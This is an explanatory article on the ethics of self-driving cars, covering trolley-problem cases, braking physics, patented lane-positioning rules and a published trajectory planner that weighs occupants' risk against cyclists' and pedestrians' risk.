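# The ethics of self-driving cars: sharing risk between occupants and others, and whether learned driving policies can follow changing personal values

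## What are the ethical choices a self-driving car makes?

A self-driving car is a car whose software steers, brakes and accelerates in place of a human driver. The ethics of self-driving cars is about how that software treats people's safety. Almost every movement in traffic changes the danger to somebody. That person may be an occupant, meaning anyone inside the self-driving car, whether or not they own it, or a third party, meaning anyone outside whom the car puts at risk, including people in other vehicles. Pedestrians and cyclists are third parties called vulnerable road users because they have no protective shell. A human driver balances all these people's safety by habit and reflex, whereas engineers settle much of the balance for a self-driving car beforehand, and for thousands of cars at once.

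The car's "choice" is therefore shorthand for its software computing one of several paths the car could physically take. The reasons for preferring that path come from the people who wrote or trained the software.

By late 2026, the cars that run with nobody at the wheel are in practice robotaxis, operated in fleets by companies that sell rides. The American leader is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported about 357,000 a week in California alone for September. Waymo counted 14 cities that month, and Popa (2026), in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*, later reported one more. Waymo currently offers no driverless freeway rides, having paused them nationwide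 in November after repeated incidents in construction zones, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The Chinese firm Baidu claims a "footprint" of 30 cities for its Apollo Go service, with fully driverless commercial rides in Dubai, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026).

Among privately owned cars, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes, but it is at Level 2 on the industry's scale from 0 to 5, and the driver stays responsible at all times, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*. Tesla now promises unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the second quarter of 2027. Even then, according to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026), owners would begin by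 adding their cars to Tesla's own managed fleet, which covers mostly small parts of six US metropolitan areas. Philosophers often discuss a private owner who tells a fully driverless car whom to protect, but such owners hardly exist yet.

### How the software drives

Driving software repeats three tasks many times a second: perception, prediction and planning. It first turns raw signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "truck" or "pedestrian". It then estimates where each object may be over the next few seconds. A pedestrian at the kerb, for example, will probably wait but might step out. Finally, it chooses a path around these objects. Uncertainty from the first two tasks carries over into planning, so the software may have to plan around an object that is probably a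 cyclist and will probably keep going straight.

Engineers can build the planner in two ways. The older way is to write a cost function, a formula that scores each possible path. The planner generates candidates (brake in lane, ease left, swerve right) and adds up penalties for coming close to an object, braking hard, crossing a lane marking and losing time. The car takes the path with the lowest score. Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences, fits this format easily. *Algorithmic decision-making in AVs* (2019) describes a utilitarian algorithm as one that works out the consequences of every available action and minimises the expected total harm. The same paper lists three problems: the formula minimises collective harm rather than anyone's individual harm, engineers still have to define the cost function, and slow or mistaken perception can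 spoil the calculation in the short time available.

The other way is to learn a policy, a rule that maps what the car observes to what it does. In imitation learning, a program adjusts itself until its outputs match what human drivers did in recordings. In reinforcement learning, a program drives, usually in simulation, and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward, which engineers set to rise with good outcomes and fall with bad ones. This takes a great deal of simulated driving. *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Apollo World, Baidu's system for training robotaxis, can generate up to 100,000 km of it a day. Developers can also mix the approaches, for instance by running hand-written checks on a learned planner's output.

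The difference matters for ethics because it affects where in the system the balance between people is set. An engineer can open a hand-written cost function and find the penalty for passing close to a cyclist. In a policy learned by imitation, the treatment of cyclists is spread over a very large number of internal parameters and reflects whatever the recorded drivers did, good or bad. Reinforcement learning lies somewhere in between, because people write the reward but the behaviour that results from training may not match what they intended.

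### From the tram to the car

The best-known way of thinking about such choices comes from a 1967 essay by the English philosopher Philippa Foot on abortion and the doctrine of double effect, the principle that a person may sometimes cause, as a side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to intend. In one of Foot's examples, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two narrow tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. The tram will kill whoever is on the track it takes. In another example, a judge can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent person and having him executed. Steering towards the one workman and framing the innocent person would each sacrifice one life to save five, but most people think the driver should steer towards the one man and recoil from the idea of the judge framing someone. Foot's explanation was that the driver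 will kill somebody whatever he does, whereas the judge would be killing one person to rescue others.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named this "the trolley problem" in a 1976 article that started a large literature. In the most famous variant, a bystander on a footbridge can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but disapprove of pushing the man, though both actions kill one person to save five. Strictly speaking, the trolley problem is the puzzle of why these judgements differ, but popular discussion of cars mostly uses the name for the choice between the one and the five.

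Lawyers began writing about self-driving cars a few years before philosophers did. *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (Nyholm, 2018) dates the first papers in philosophy and ethics journals to 2014. In a paper from around that time, later posted as *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2020), the transport researcher Noah Goodall argued that other automated vehicles did not face the same choice between crashes. Every aircraft collision is a catastrophe, so an aircraft has no better crash to steer for, and a vehicle on a guided track can avoid a collision in only one dimension. A car on a road can compare several possible crashes and head for the least damaging. Goodall concluded that automated cars will almost certainly crash, that some of the decisions before those crashes will have a moral component, and that there is no obvious way to encode complex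 human morals in software.

Nyholm argues that having the car hand control back to a person is not a good general rule, because human reactions are typically too slow. He compares leaving crashes out of the programming to leaving the lifeboats off the Titanic because the ship was thought unsinkable. The subject became less hypothetical in February 2016, when one of Google's cars drove into a bus in California, the first crash that a self-driving car had plainly caused. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

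### Three standard cases

A collision choice is a situation in which some collision is unavoidable and the car's action settles whom it hits. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, set out three of them, which have become the standard set:

- (a) The car stays on course and kills several pedestrians, or swerves and kills one passer-by.
- (b) The car stays on course and kills one pedestrian, or swerves and kills its own passenger.
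- (c) The car stays on course and kills several pedestrians, or swerves and kills its own passenger.

Case (a) is Foot's tram problem moved to a public road. Only third parties are in danger, and swerving would kill fewer of them. In case (b), one person dies either way, so the question is whether it matters that one of the two is riding in the car. In case (c), these two considerations conflict, and Bonnefon and colleagues foresaw a problem here. Someone who would have the car swerve in (a) because fewer people die has the same reason to have it kill the passenger in (c). But buyers may well think their own safety should come first, and surveys find that people are more willing to praise a car that sacrifices its passenger than to buy one. Manufacturers and regulators therefore have three aims that may be incompatible: being consistent, avoiding public outrage, and not discouraging buyers.

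In (b) and (c), the car protects its passenger by staying on course. Nyholm describes the reverse case, in which a heavy obstacle appears in front of a car carrying five people, who will all die unless the car swerves onto the pavement and kills a pedestrian. Under a rule never to swerve, the passenger in (c) would live, but all five people in Nyholm's case would die. Whether the car should put its occupants first and whether it may turn towards someone who was not in its way are therefore separate questions.

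Other cases vary who the third parties are. In one of Goodall's, which Nyholm recounts, the car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car programmed to minimise expected harm would steer towards the person who took the precaution. Many people find this unfair, and some riders might even conclude that they were safer without a helmet.

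People disagree about how often cases like these occur in real traffic. Bonnefon and colleagues anticipated this dispute, arguing that even improbable events will happen once millions of self-driving cars are on the road, and that programmers need a rule for them even if they never happen. The second argument is stronger, because software with no special rule for case (c) will still do something in that case. If it brakes in a straight line, the programmers have in effect chosen that response.

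### The room a cyclist gets

A self-driving car makes most of its ethical choices in ordinary driving, when nobody is about to die. Suppose it comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with traffic approaching. It can pass close to the cyclist, which is more dangerous for the cyclist, or move out towards the oncoming lane, which is more dangerous for the car's occupants. It can also wait behind, which is safe for nearly everyone but takes longer. The choice affects each person's risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to that person.

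To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a close pass carries 3 units of risk for the cyclist and 1 for the occupant, while a wide pass carries 1 for the cyclist and 2 for the occupant. A cost function that counts everyone's risk equally scores the close pass at 4 and the wide pass at 3, so the car chooses the wide pass. If the function counts the occupant's risk three times, the same risks give scores of 6 and 7, and the car chooses the close pass. Waiting behind the cyclist would be safer than either pass, but a planner that gave no value to time would hardly ever overtake, so the function also has to penalize delay.

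The difference is tiny on any single occasion but adds up over a fleet. If the closer pass adds one chance in a million of hitting the cyclist, a hundred million such passes add about a hundred collisions, and cyclists, not passengers, bear the harm. Fleets drive enough for such small risks to matter. Waymo reported more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026.

Trolley cases leave all this out because they assume that everyone knows what each option will do. Nyholm points out that the people who program a car know neither which situations it will meet nor how they will end, so they must decide by assessing risks. According to Nyholm, this is why Goodall came to favour an ethics of risk management, while still valuing the thought experiments as a way to stress-test ideas. The two kinds of choice overlap. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a car may avoid a motorcycle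 by swerving into a wall, given that the car's passenger is more likely to survive hitting the wall than the rider is to survive being hit by the car. This collision choice depends on probabilities, and the same weight could decide both this choice and how much room the car gives the cyclist.

### Two disputes

If every self-driving car's software weighs occupants' safety against that of third parties, somebody has to set that weight. Philosophers call the part of the software that fixes it an ethics setting. Bonnefon and colleagues list consumers, manufacturers and governments as candidates to control it. Some philosophers want each user to choose, so that the car follows that person's moral views, while others want one setting for everybody, partly because they fear what some users would choose. Robotaxi passengers don't own the car, so in practice the company that runs the fleet chooses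 the setting, within the limits of the law.

The other dispute is whether a learned driving policy can and should follow a person's changing values, supposing that those values should count for something in how their car drives. They may vary with circumstances, as when a parent who would accept some extra risk alone would refuse it with a child in the back seat. They may also shift over the years. Nyholm thinks attitudes to self-driving cars will probably change as people get real experience of them, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the opinions they had measured, when the issue was new to the public, might not last. With a hand-written cost function, following such a change could mean editing a number. A learned policy has no single number to edit, and if it is fixed, meaning that nobody updates it after installation, it will keep balancing risk between occupants and others as it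 learned to in training. A fixed policy might still follow its user, perhaps by taking the user's current preferences as an extra input. Whether it can is partly an engineering question, but whether it should follow every change, including a passing whim, is an ethical one. One compulsory setting for all cars would not solve the problem, because a society's values also change, and someone would have to notice the change and update every car.

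## Do self-driving cars really face choices between lives?

Some engineers think self-driving cars will never have to choose between lives. In August 2026, David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, called the self-driving car's trolley problem a myth, arguing that such a car could, in theory, always prevent an accident. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* reported the claim and added a sceptical "Really?" *What About Applied Fairness?* (2018) makes the milder claim that developers in a sense solve the problem by making such situations rarer, and that people who want an answer before the cars go on sale are holding them to a superhuman standard.

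Taken literally, Twohig's claim is wrong for any car that travels at a useful speed. Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher who worked with automotive engineers at Stanford, pointed out in The Conversation that a car moving faster than walking pace cannot avoid a child who runs into the road at the last second. A car's stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is how quickly it slows down. With hard braking on a dry road (8 m/s²), a car needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 4 metres from 30 km/h, even if the software reacts instantly. The car can slow down beside parked vans, as careful drivers do, but it cannot drive that slowly everywhere. It also cannot control a truck that crosses into its lane.

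An unavoidable collision is a collision choice only if the car could hit somebody else instead. Nobody knows how often that happens. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* repeats Samuel Schwartz's calculation that, with an estimated 12 trillion miles driven worldwide each year, even one such case per 12 billion miles would mean about 1,000 a year. At that supposed rate, the 270 million driverless miles that Waymo had reported by mid-2026 would have had roughly one chance in 44 of including even one case, so finding none would prove very little.

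The crashes that have shaped the debate were not choices between lives. Nyholm describes a 2016 crash in which a man died when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, drove into a white truck that its sensors had not detected. Himmelreich treats the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe as a sign of how hard everyday situations are. The construction-zone incidents that led Waymo to pause its freeway rides also raised doubts about whether its cars could interpret the road ahead. To establish that a car chose between collisions, investigators would need planning records showing that it could have taken another path and whom the software predicted it would hit on each. If a car swerves away from a pedestrian and hits a parked van, the damage alone does not show whether the software compared the two collisions or steered toward what it had classified as a gap.

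### Why braking usually wins

Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Google's X, said in 2016 that the answer to these dilemmas was almost always to "slam on the brakes". Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, works out why. The argument concerns a well-maintained car that will hit something whether it brakes in a straight line or swerves while braking, where neither obstacle is another vehicle on the road. Davnall holds that the car should brake in a straight line, for reasons that begin with the tyres:

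1. The car is dangerous because it is moving, so it should lose as much speed as it can before the impact. Rosén and Sander, whose figures Davnall cites, found that a pedestrian's risk of dying was more than twice as high at 50 km/h as at 40 km/h, and more than five times as high as at 30 km/h.
2. Only the tyres can slow or turn the car. The patch of a rolling tyre that touches the road is momentarily still relative to it, so it grips through static friction. A sliding tyre has only kinetic friction, which is weaker.
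3. Static friction has a limit, and braking and steering both draw on it. A car that steers sharply must brake less and hit things faster, or else exceed the limit and skid.
4. A skidding car is hard for other people to avoid, and it may spin. It is then less likely to hit things with its front, the part that manufacturers shape to protect pedestrians and occupants. In figures that Davnall takes from Richards, a driver's risk of dying in a 30 mph impact is 3% in a frontal crash but 25% when the blow comes from the driver's side. At 40 mph, it is 17% and 85%.

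Swerving leaves a car less grip for braking, as a rough calculation shows. In the usual simplified model, b² + s² can be no greater than L², where b is the deceleration from braking, s is the sideways acceleration from steering, and L is the most that the tyres can provide. If L is 8 m/s² and a person appears ten metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, a car that uses all its grip to brake hits that person at about 21 km/h. If it uses 6 m/s² for steering, only about 5.3 m/s² is left for braking, and after ten metres it is heading for somebody else at about 34 km/h.

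But the same model also gives a reason to swerve, because the distance a car needs to stop grows with the square of its speed, whereas the distance it needs to move aside grows only in proportion to its speed. At 72 km/h, the same car needs 25 metres to stop but only about 14 to move two metres sideways, ignoring the grip it would need to straighten up again. It could therefore steer round something 20 metres ahead that it could not stop for, provided that the space alongside was empty. Davnall distrusts even an apparently empty verge, which may hide a bump or a ditch. The case against swerving therefore rests as much on uncertainty about the car's surroundings as on the limits of its tyres' grip.

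A self-driving car lacks much of the information it would need to choose between lives. Its sensors see a crowd from the side, so they may miss people standing behind others, and they cannot reliably identify who is frail. People also react to the car. Children who have run into the road may jump back onto the pavement, into the path of a car that has swerved to miss them. Some published dilemmas depend on whether a pedestrian is drunk or has a criminal record. A car would have no time to look this up in an emergency, so it would have to gather such data about everyone around it all the time, which Davnall regards as a massive breach of privacy.

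The number of people in danger is harder to dismiss. Suppose that braking means hitting a group at 30 km/h and swerving means hitting one person at 50 km/h. On Rosén and Sander's figures, that one person is more than five times as likely to die as each member of the group, so swerving would save lives on average only if the group contained at least six people. Swerving would therefore be better if the group were large enough, and Davnall admits that it is tempting to say so. But Davnall argues that a car cannot count people, or predict what they will do, well enough for designers to build in such an exception. Better sensors could weaken the point about counting, but they would not make pedestrians more predictable.

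Davnall claims less for cases with several vehicles. If a truck is coming head-on, stopping does little to protect the car's occupants, and mounting a low kerb before braking may be safer for them. If a tarpaulin blows into the road while a truck is following too closely, a car that brakes as hard as possible may avoid a sheet of plastic but risks the truck running into it. Davnall asks whether a car should ever brake less hard to protect its occupants from a vehicle behind, which would put whatever is in front at greater risk. This choice weighs occupants against third parties even though the car doesn't swerve. Davnall leans towards full braking here too, but claims only that the policy is good enough to be worth considering.

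### What the tram leaves out

Philosophers have objected to the comparison with trolley cases on other grounds. A trolley case is a choice between collisions in which the decision-maker knows exactly what each option will do. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, list three differences between facing such a case and programming a car. They think it would be an unacceptable omission to leave a car unprepared for terrible situations, but they consider the trolley literature a poor guide to preparing it.

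One difference is who decides and when. The person at the railway switch decides alone, in seconds, based on two or three facts. Engineers, lawyers, manufacturers, citizens and others decide how a car responds, and they can negotiate for years and consider anything relevant. As Davnall notes, this holds them to a higher standard, because the law forgives a panicking driver partly for having had no time to think.

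Trolley cases also leave out responsibility. Nyholm and Smids cite the philosopher Allen Wood, who observed that railways normally keep bystanders away from their switches, and that a bystander who got to one would be criminally liable for any death that followed. On the road, it matters who caused the danger, who had a duty to prevent it and who will be held responsible for it afterwards. A rule that considers only the number of deaths would treat a pedestrian on a crossing the same as a driver who had run a red light.

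The remaining difference is uncertainty, which trolley cases leave out. In Nyholm and Smids's version of the case with five passengers and a pedestrian on the pavement, the obstacle is an oncoming truck. The car can only estimate the truck's path and weight, how slippery the road is, and how likely each passenger is to survive. The truck driver may brake, and the pedestrian may step aside. Many people who would refuse an action certain to kill the pedestrian might accept a 1% chance of killing him to save five others. A 10% chance is harder to judge.

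Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, suspects that the standard story may be technically impossible, because the car must be unable to avoid a crash yet have enough control to choose the victim. If the car's systems have failed, it probably cannot choose. If they are working and the car is going slowly, it can choose, but a passenger would probably survive hitting a wall, while a pedestrian might not survive being hit. At a speed that would kill the passenger too, the car may not have the time or tyre grip to steer. Himmelreich offers this only as a worry, since it depends on engineering facts that philosophy cannot settle. The worry is strongest when the choice is between a passenger and a pedestrian, because a car at moderate speed could kill either of two pedestrians and still have enough grip to steer somewhat.

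*The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) bases its objection on how the software works. Roff expected self-driving cars to rely on a partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical model for acting on incomplete information. The software assigns a probability to each possible state of the road, takes the action with the best expected reward over time, observes the result and repeats. It makes a long series of small decisions, each of which can correct the last, and never faces the single either-or choice of a trolley problem.

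A learning system also needs practice. Roff mentions researchers who taught a drone to navigate by letting it crash more than 11,500 times. To train a car for trolley cases, developers would have to simulate them hundreds or thousands of times and reward the right choice, so they would already need to know which choice was right. Roff would rather examine which rewards designers pick and how they settle conflicts between goals such as comfort and saving energy. This is a better focus, but the moral question remains, because a designer who writes a penalty for collisions still has to decide whether every collision counts the same.

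### What idealised cases are good for

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) argues that trolley cases would matter even if cars never faced one. Keeling compares them to the ideal gas law, which assumes that gas particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No real gas fits these assumptions, but the law describes many real gases well. Keeling argues that philosophers can similarly simplify a situation to find out which features of an act make it right or wrong. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* likewise holds that an unrealistic case can still be useful, and that critics must explain which difference prevents its lesson from applying to real situations.

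In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can either brake and let the motorcycle kill the people in the crowd, or save them by accelerating into the motorcyclist, who would die. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake, which suggests that it also matters whether the car does harm or merely allows it. A cost function that only minimises total harm would not capture this distinction.

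Keeling also has an answer on uncertainty. In the standard theory of choice under risk, the decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total. Trolley cases help to settle the values, and the probabilities come from elsewhere. Suppose that a passenger has a 2% chance of dying if the car stays in its lane, while a pedestrian has a 1% chance of dying if it swerves. The car should swerve if the two deaths count equally, but stay in its lane if killing a pedestrian is three times as bad as letting its passenger die.

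Davnall rejects the philosopher Derek Parfit's advice to ask first what would be right if we knew all the facts, and only then deal with risk. Davnall borrows a counterexample from Barbara Fried of Stanford. Building a sports stadium carries a small risk that somebody will die. The hard moral question for the city's planners is how much to spend on safety, not how many lives a stadium is worth, so they have to consider risk from the start.

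Who is right depends on what kind of principle a trolley case yields. A weight, such as "three times as bad", can be applied to a 1% risk by multiplying. With a prohibition, such as never killing a bystander to save others, somebody still has to decide how small a risk to bystanders is acceptable, because a car forbidden to impose any risk on them could not drive at all.

Some philosophers have used trolley cases to design algorithms that compare everyone's chances of survival and select the permissible crash. Keeling gives up this use, accepting as decisive the objection that such algorithms require knowledge a car will not have and explicit rules that do not fit the way engineers build learned software. In Keeling's view, trolley cases can still advise designers about what matters. Himmelreich doubts that even this is the right kind of answer, because people disagree deeply about such cases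 and a society needs a compromise it can live with. Keeling agrees that the public has to accept the result, but replies that a popular rule can still be immoral.

### One death per billion kilometres

Himmelreich would start instead from a car approaching a pedestrian crossing with a poor view of the pavement. A human driver slows down by feel, but an engineer has to define "slow down" precisely, and that definition then applies to every car with that software at every crossing. Copying human drivers would not solve the problem, because they treat people differently. Himmelreich cites research in Portland in which twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as white ones, and the black pedestrians waited a third longer. The law may even encourage such differences. American courts base damages partly on the victim's lost income, so a manufacturer could limit its liability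 by having its cars drive more carefully in rich areas than in poor ones.

In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) call the sharing of risk in ordinary traffic a "continuous trolley problem" that braking does not solve. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) argue that small shifts of risk add up, over enough miles, to a choice of who dies. A bull bar is a metal frame on the front of a vehicle that can protect the vehicle in a collision but worsen a pedestrian's injuries.

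Two versions of a car's software could cause the same number of deaths but distribute them differently. Suppose that with the first version, three occupants and one cyclist die for every billion kilometres driven. The second version keeps a little further from oncoming traffic and a little closer to cyclists, and two occupants and two cyclists die over the same distance. Nobody watching a single journey could tell the versions apart, but over a trillion kilometres, choosing the second instead of the first would shift 1,000 deaths from occupants to cyclists. If every car in the world made the same change, it would shift about 19,000 deaths a year, based on Schwartz's figure for the world's driving.

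Such a shift would be very hard to detect. Over Waymo's 270 million miles (about 435 million kilometres), it would move less than half a death on average, so counting deaths would not reveal it. An outsider would have to examine the software or measure something that happens more often, such as how closely the cars pass cyclists.

Choosing between the two versions differs from a trolley case in ways that may matter morally. The designer does not know who will die, and each cyclist faces only a tiny extra risk. The cyclists might also be safer with either version than among human drivers. But the designer can know roughly how many people in each group will die, and can change those numbers.

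The engineers are therefore right that straight-line braking is the best rule available in most emergencies, but they would be wrong to conclude that their cars do not choose between lives. Trolley cases can help people decide what should count in that choice, such as whether killing someone is worse than letting someone die, but they cannot be used to determine the probabilities or how much risk is acceptable. A company that says its cars simply brake has described only the last second or two before a crash, without saying how fast the cars drive past a school or how much room they leave a cyclist. Those decisions affect how often emergencies happen and who is endangered by them.

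## How does driving software divide risk between occupants and others?

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling between a truck in the lane on its left and a cyclist near the kerb on its right. Moving away from the truck brings the car closer to the cyclist. The car's occupants would bear most of the harm from hitting the truck, while the cyclist would bear most of the harm from being hit. The car's position across the lane therefore affects how risk is divided between its occupants and the cyclist.

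An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. In it, every extra 25 cm of space on either side halves the chance of a collision there, and equal gaps carry equal chances. Hitting the cyclist would harm the cyclist four times as much as hitting the truck would harm the car's occupant. A cost function that counts both people equally then puts the car 25 cm to the truck's side of the midpoint. If the function gives the occupant's risk triple weight, the best position is only 5 cm to that side. Hardly anyone on the pavement would notice this 20 cm shift, but it cuts the occupant's risk by 42% and raises the cyclist's by 73%. The total risk rises by 15%.

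Risk is probability multiplied by harm. If harm is scored from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst), an occupant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of suffering a harm of 0.1 has a risk of 0.0001, and so does a cyclist with a 1 in 10,000 chance of suffering a harm of 1. This figure is the average harm each would suffer if the same situation happened many times. Multiplying puts a likely bruise and an unlikely death on one scale, so a planner can add or compare them. It leaves open whose risk should count for more, and whether a small chance of something terrible is no worse than a large chance of something minor.

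### A wider gap for trucks and cyclists

*Controlling Vehicle Lateral Lane Positioning* (Dolgov and Urmson, 2014), a Google patent, describes an early answer to the truck-and-cyclist problem, in which software sets the car's distances from nearby objects directly instead of multiplying probabilities by harms. The software classifies each object by type, size and speed, estimates when and where the car will be alongside it, and looks up how much space to leave. The stored distances may come from observations of human drivers or from traffic guidelines. The software then gives each distance a weight and works out a path that respects them as far as possible, within limits on sudden steering that passengers would notice.

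The distances reflect both parts of risk, likelihood and severity. The car leaves more room beside a truck because trucks tend to wobble, which makes a collision more likely. It leaves more room beside a motorcyclist, cyclist or pedestrian because a collision would be more severe. But the engineers combine likelihood and severity by judgement when they fill in the table, so the table doesn't show how much of one they traded for the other.

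Conflicts arise when the car does not have room to keep every gap. Dolgov and Urmson suggest treating the distance to a pedestrian as a hard limit, which the car may not break, and the distance to a guard rail or a small car as a soft one. A self-driving car between a truck and a small car would move towards the small car, giving its own occupants more room from the truck and the people in the small car less room. A continuation of the same patent, *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning* (Dolgov and Urmson, 2015), sets out the order of priority in its claims. The self-driving car leaves a wider gap for a motorcycle or a truck than for a car, and if it has a motorcycle on one side and a truck on the other, it leaves more room for the motorcycle. The claims do not list bicycles, but if the software treated them like motorcycles, the car in the opening example would keep closer to the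 truck.

A patent records what a company wanted to protect, which may differ from what its cars did then or do now. But these two patents show that engineers were ranking road users more than a decade ago to handle lane-keeping in ordinary driving.

### Estimating the harm

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced the table with a calculation. They developed their planner at the Technical University of Munich, released its code, and published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. The planner works in a loop:

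1. It generates many possible paths, which differ in how far the car would travel along the road and how far to the side. For each path, it estimates a risk for every road user it has detected, including the self-driving car itself.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a set limit on risk, for instance, falls to a lower level.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the highest level that has any paths in it.
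4. The car starts along the path with the lowest cost. One time step later, the planner begins again.

The planner estimates the probability of a collision from a neural network's predictions of where each of the other road users will go. For each one, the network gives a most likely path with a bell-shaped spread of other possible positions around it, and the planner calculates how likely the car's outline is to overlap with theirs. This accounts only for uncertainty about what other people will do, because the planner assumes that the car has detected everyone, has measured their positions exactly and will follow its own path perfectly. The planner also has to allow some risk, because a car that allowed none would never move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

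The harm estimate starts from how abruptly a collision would change each party's speed. For road users A and B, with masses m and speeds v, the change for A is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which they approach each other. It is zero for two vehicles driving side by side at the same speed, and 30 m/s for two that meet head-on at 15 m/s each. The fraction in front divides that speed between them so that the lighter party gets the larger share.

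If an 1,800 kg car hit a standing 80 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s (36 km/h), the car's speed would change by 80/1,880 × 10, or about 0.4 m/s, and the pedestrian's by 1,800/1,880 × 10, or about 9.6 m/s. The occupants would feel a slight jolt, while the pedestrian would be thrown to nearly the car's original speed. In a collision with an 18-tonne truck at the same closing speed, the car would be the lighter vehicle, and its speed would change by 9.1 m/s while the truck's changed by 0.9 m/s.

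A second formula turns the change in speed into harm between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

This is a logistic curve, which starts near 0, climbs steeply and levels off near 1. The constants c₀ and c₁ set where it climbs and how steeply, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated these constants from the US government's Crash Report Sampling System, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They defined H as the probability of an injury that doctors grade as serious or worse.

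With invented constants (c₀ = 5, c₁ = 0.5 and no adjustment for the area), the collision above gives a harm of about 0.45 for the pedestrian and 0.01 for the car's occupant. If the car hit the pedestrian at 5 m/s instead, the pedestrian's harm would be 0.07. Such a curve therefore strongly favors slowing down near pedestrians, even when the planner cannot make a collision less likely.

The harm formula also contains moral decisions. It has no inputs for age or gender, so the planner cannot favour the young. It has no input for helmets either, so the planner would not steer towards a motorcyclist because they wore one. Geisslinger and colleagues also declined to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. As a result, the curve is nearly flat once a serious injury is almost certain, and the formula assigns hardly more harm to a crash that would probably kill someone than to one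 that would probably break a leg badly.

At each moment along a path, a collision with a given person has its own probability and harm. The planner multiplies the two and takes the highest product as the path's risk for that person, because adding the products would count the same possible collision many times. As a result, a path that keeps the car close to a cyclist for five seconds gets no higher a risk score than one that comes equally close for an instant.

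### From risks to a path

Before weighing risk against comfort and travel time, the planner applies a limit called the maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed this limit and the car could stay behind instead, it stays behind, however much time it would lose. Without the limit, a large enough saving in time could outweigh any risk. For this check, the planner combines the self-driving car's risks from different collisions using the formula 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)…, so risks of 1% and 2% combine to 2.98%. It does not do this for other people, because the car has less information about the dangers they face. In some emergencies every path exceeds the limit, and the planner then considers only risk.

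In ordinary driving, a path's cost is the sum of its costs for risk, comfort and mobility (how quickly the car gets to its destination). The risk part has four terms:

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

The preprint prints the last term as J_B, which would cancel out the first, but the accompanying text shows that Geisslinger and colleagues meant J_R. Each w is a weight that somebody has to choose. The terms are:

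- J_B is the average risk of all the road users. Lowering it lowers the total risk, which is the utilitarian aim.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users. It penalises paths that load risk onto a few people.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anybody could suffer on the path, however improbable, raised to a power γ of at least 1. This is a version of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person does best.
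- J_R adds up the risks of people who are partly responsible for the danger, each multiplied by a degree of responsibility r between 0 and 1. Because it is subtracted, those people's risks count for less.

These terms can favor different maneuvers. In the table below, the car can pass the cyclist closely or keep nearer to the truck. The risks are invented and given in ten-thousandths, and the truck driver's risk is small enough to ignore.

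| Path | Occupant's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average (J_B) | Difference (J_E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer the cyclist | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Nearer the truck | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The car's choice can change even when the road and its estimates of danger stay the same. If only the average risk counts, the car passes close to the cyclist, since 3.5 is less than 4. If the difference in risk counts a quarter as much as the average, the totals become 4.75 for passing close to the cyclist and 4.5 for moving towards the truck, so the car moves towards the truck. If the cyclist is also riding against the rules, with a responsibility of 0.5, the cyclist's risk is halved in the average. The totals fall to 3.25 and 3.75, and the car moves back towards the cyclist.

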